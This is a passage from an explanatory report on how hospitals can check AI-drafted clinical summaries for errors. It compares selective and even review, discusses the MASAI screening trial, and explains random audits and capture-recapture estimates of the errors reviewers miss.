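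Selective checking can reduce harm even if it lets more errors through. Suppose 1,000 summaries contain 50 errors, 15 of them in high-risk items, and a doctor who spreads her attention evenly catches half of the high-risk errors and half of the others. If she concentrates on the high-risk items, she might catch 90% of those errors and 20% of the rest. She would then miss about 30 errors instead of 25, but only one or two high-risk errors instead of seven or eight.

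| How the doctor checks | High-risk errors that escape | Other errors that escape | All errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 7.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| High-risk items first | 1.5 | 28 | 29.5 |

A hospital that counted only the total number of errors would conclude that its review had got worse. It would have to grade errors by severity to see the improvement.

The items are hard to choose in advance. A list of allergies and doses would not have caught the blood clot or the ketoacidosis that physicians overlooked in the portal-message experiment, because the error in those drafts was a missed emergency. A doctor who gets used to checking the list may stop thinking about everything else. Selective checking also conflicts with ACSQHC's requirement that clinicians review all outputs, and a doctor who skipped a section would still be responsible for it.

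The best evidence for concentrating review comes from MASAI, a Swedish screening trial in which only the mammograms with the highest AI risk scores got a second reader. Missed cancers did not increase, and the trial tested clinicians on a task where cancers were rare. But the hospital could use the AI's score to identify which mammograms needed a second reader. Ordinary AI checkers could hardly distinguish notes with an omission from intact ones, so a hospital that sent the lowest-scoring summaries to a second doctor would often pick the wrong ones.

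A hospital can audit a random sample of summaries without a risk score. An independent clinician compares the source, the AI draft and the signed version for, say, 300 summaries a quarter. The audit can fix few errors directly, because most summaries are not in the sample, but it lets the hospital estimate how many errors reviewers miss, including kinds nobody thought to list.

The estimate is imprecise when errors are rare. If the clinician finds no errors in 300 signed summaries, the hospital can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% contain an error she would recognize. If she overlooks half of the errors, as the Stanford clinicians did with omissions, the upper limit on the actual error rate is about 2%. At Stanford's pace of 11.4 minutes per review, checking all 300 summaries would take 57 hours.

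Two readers who review the same summaries separately can estimate how many errors they both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one reader finds 20 errors and the other finds 18, with 12 in common. The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 20 errors, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all errors, there were about 30, of which the two readers together found 26 and missed 4. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, such as when a summary leaves out something from an old note.

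Auditing a random sample of summaries does not by itself give doctors a reason to check more. If the hospital rewards them for error-free summaries in the sample, the same problem arises as with any pay for accuracy. A hospital can use the sample to see when detection has fallen and it should add a second reader or protect more time for review. No published audit appears to have followed the same clinicians to see whether they caught a smaller share of errors as their summarizer improved.
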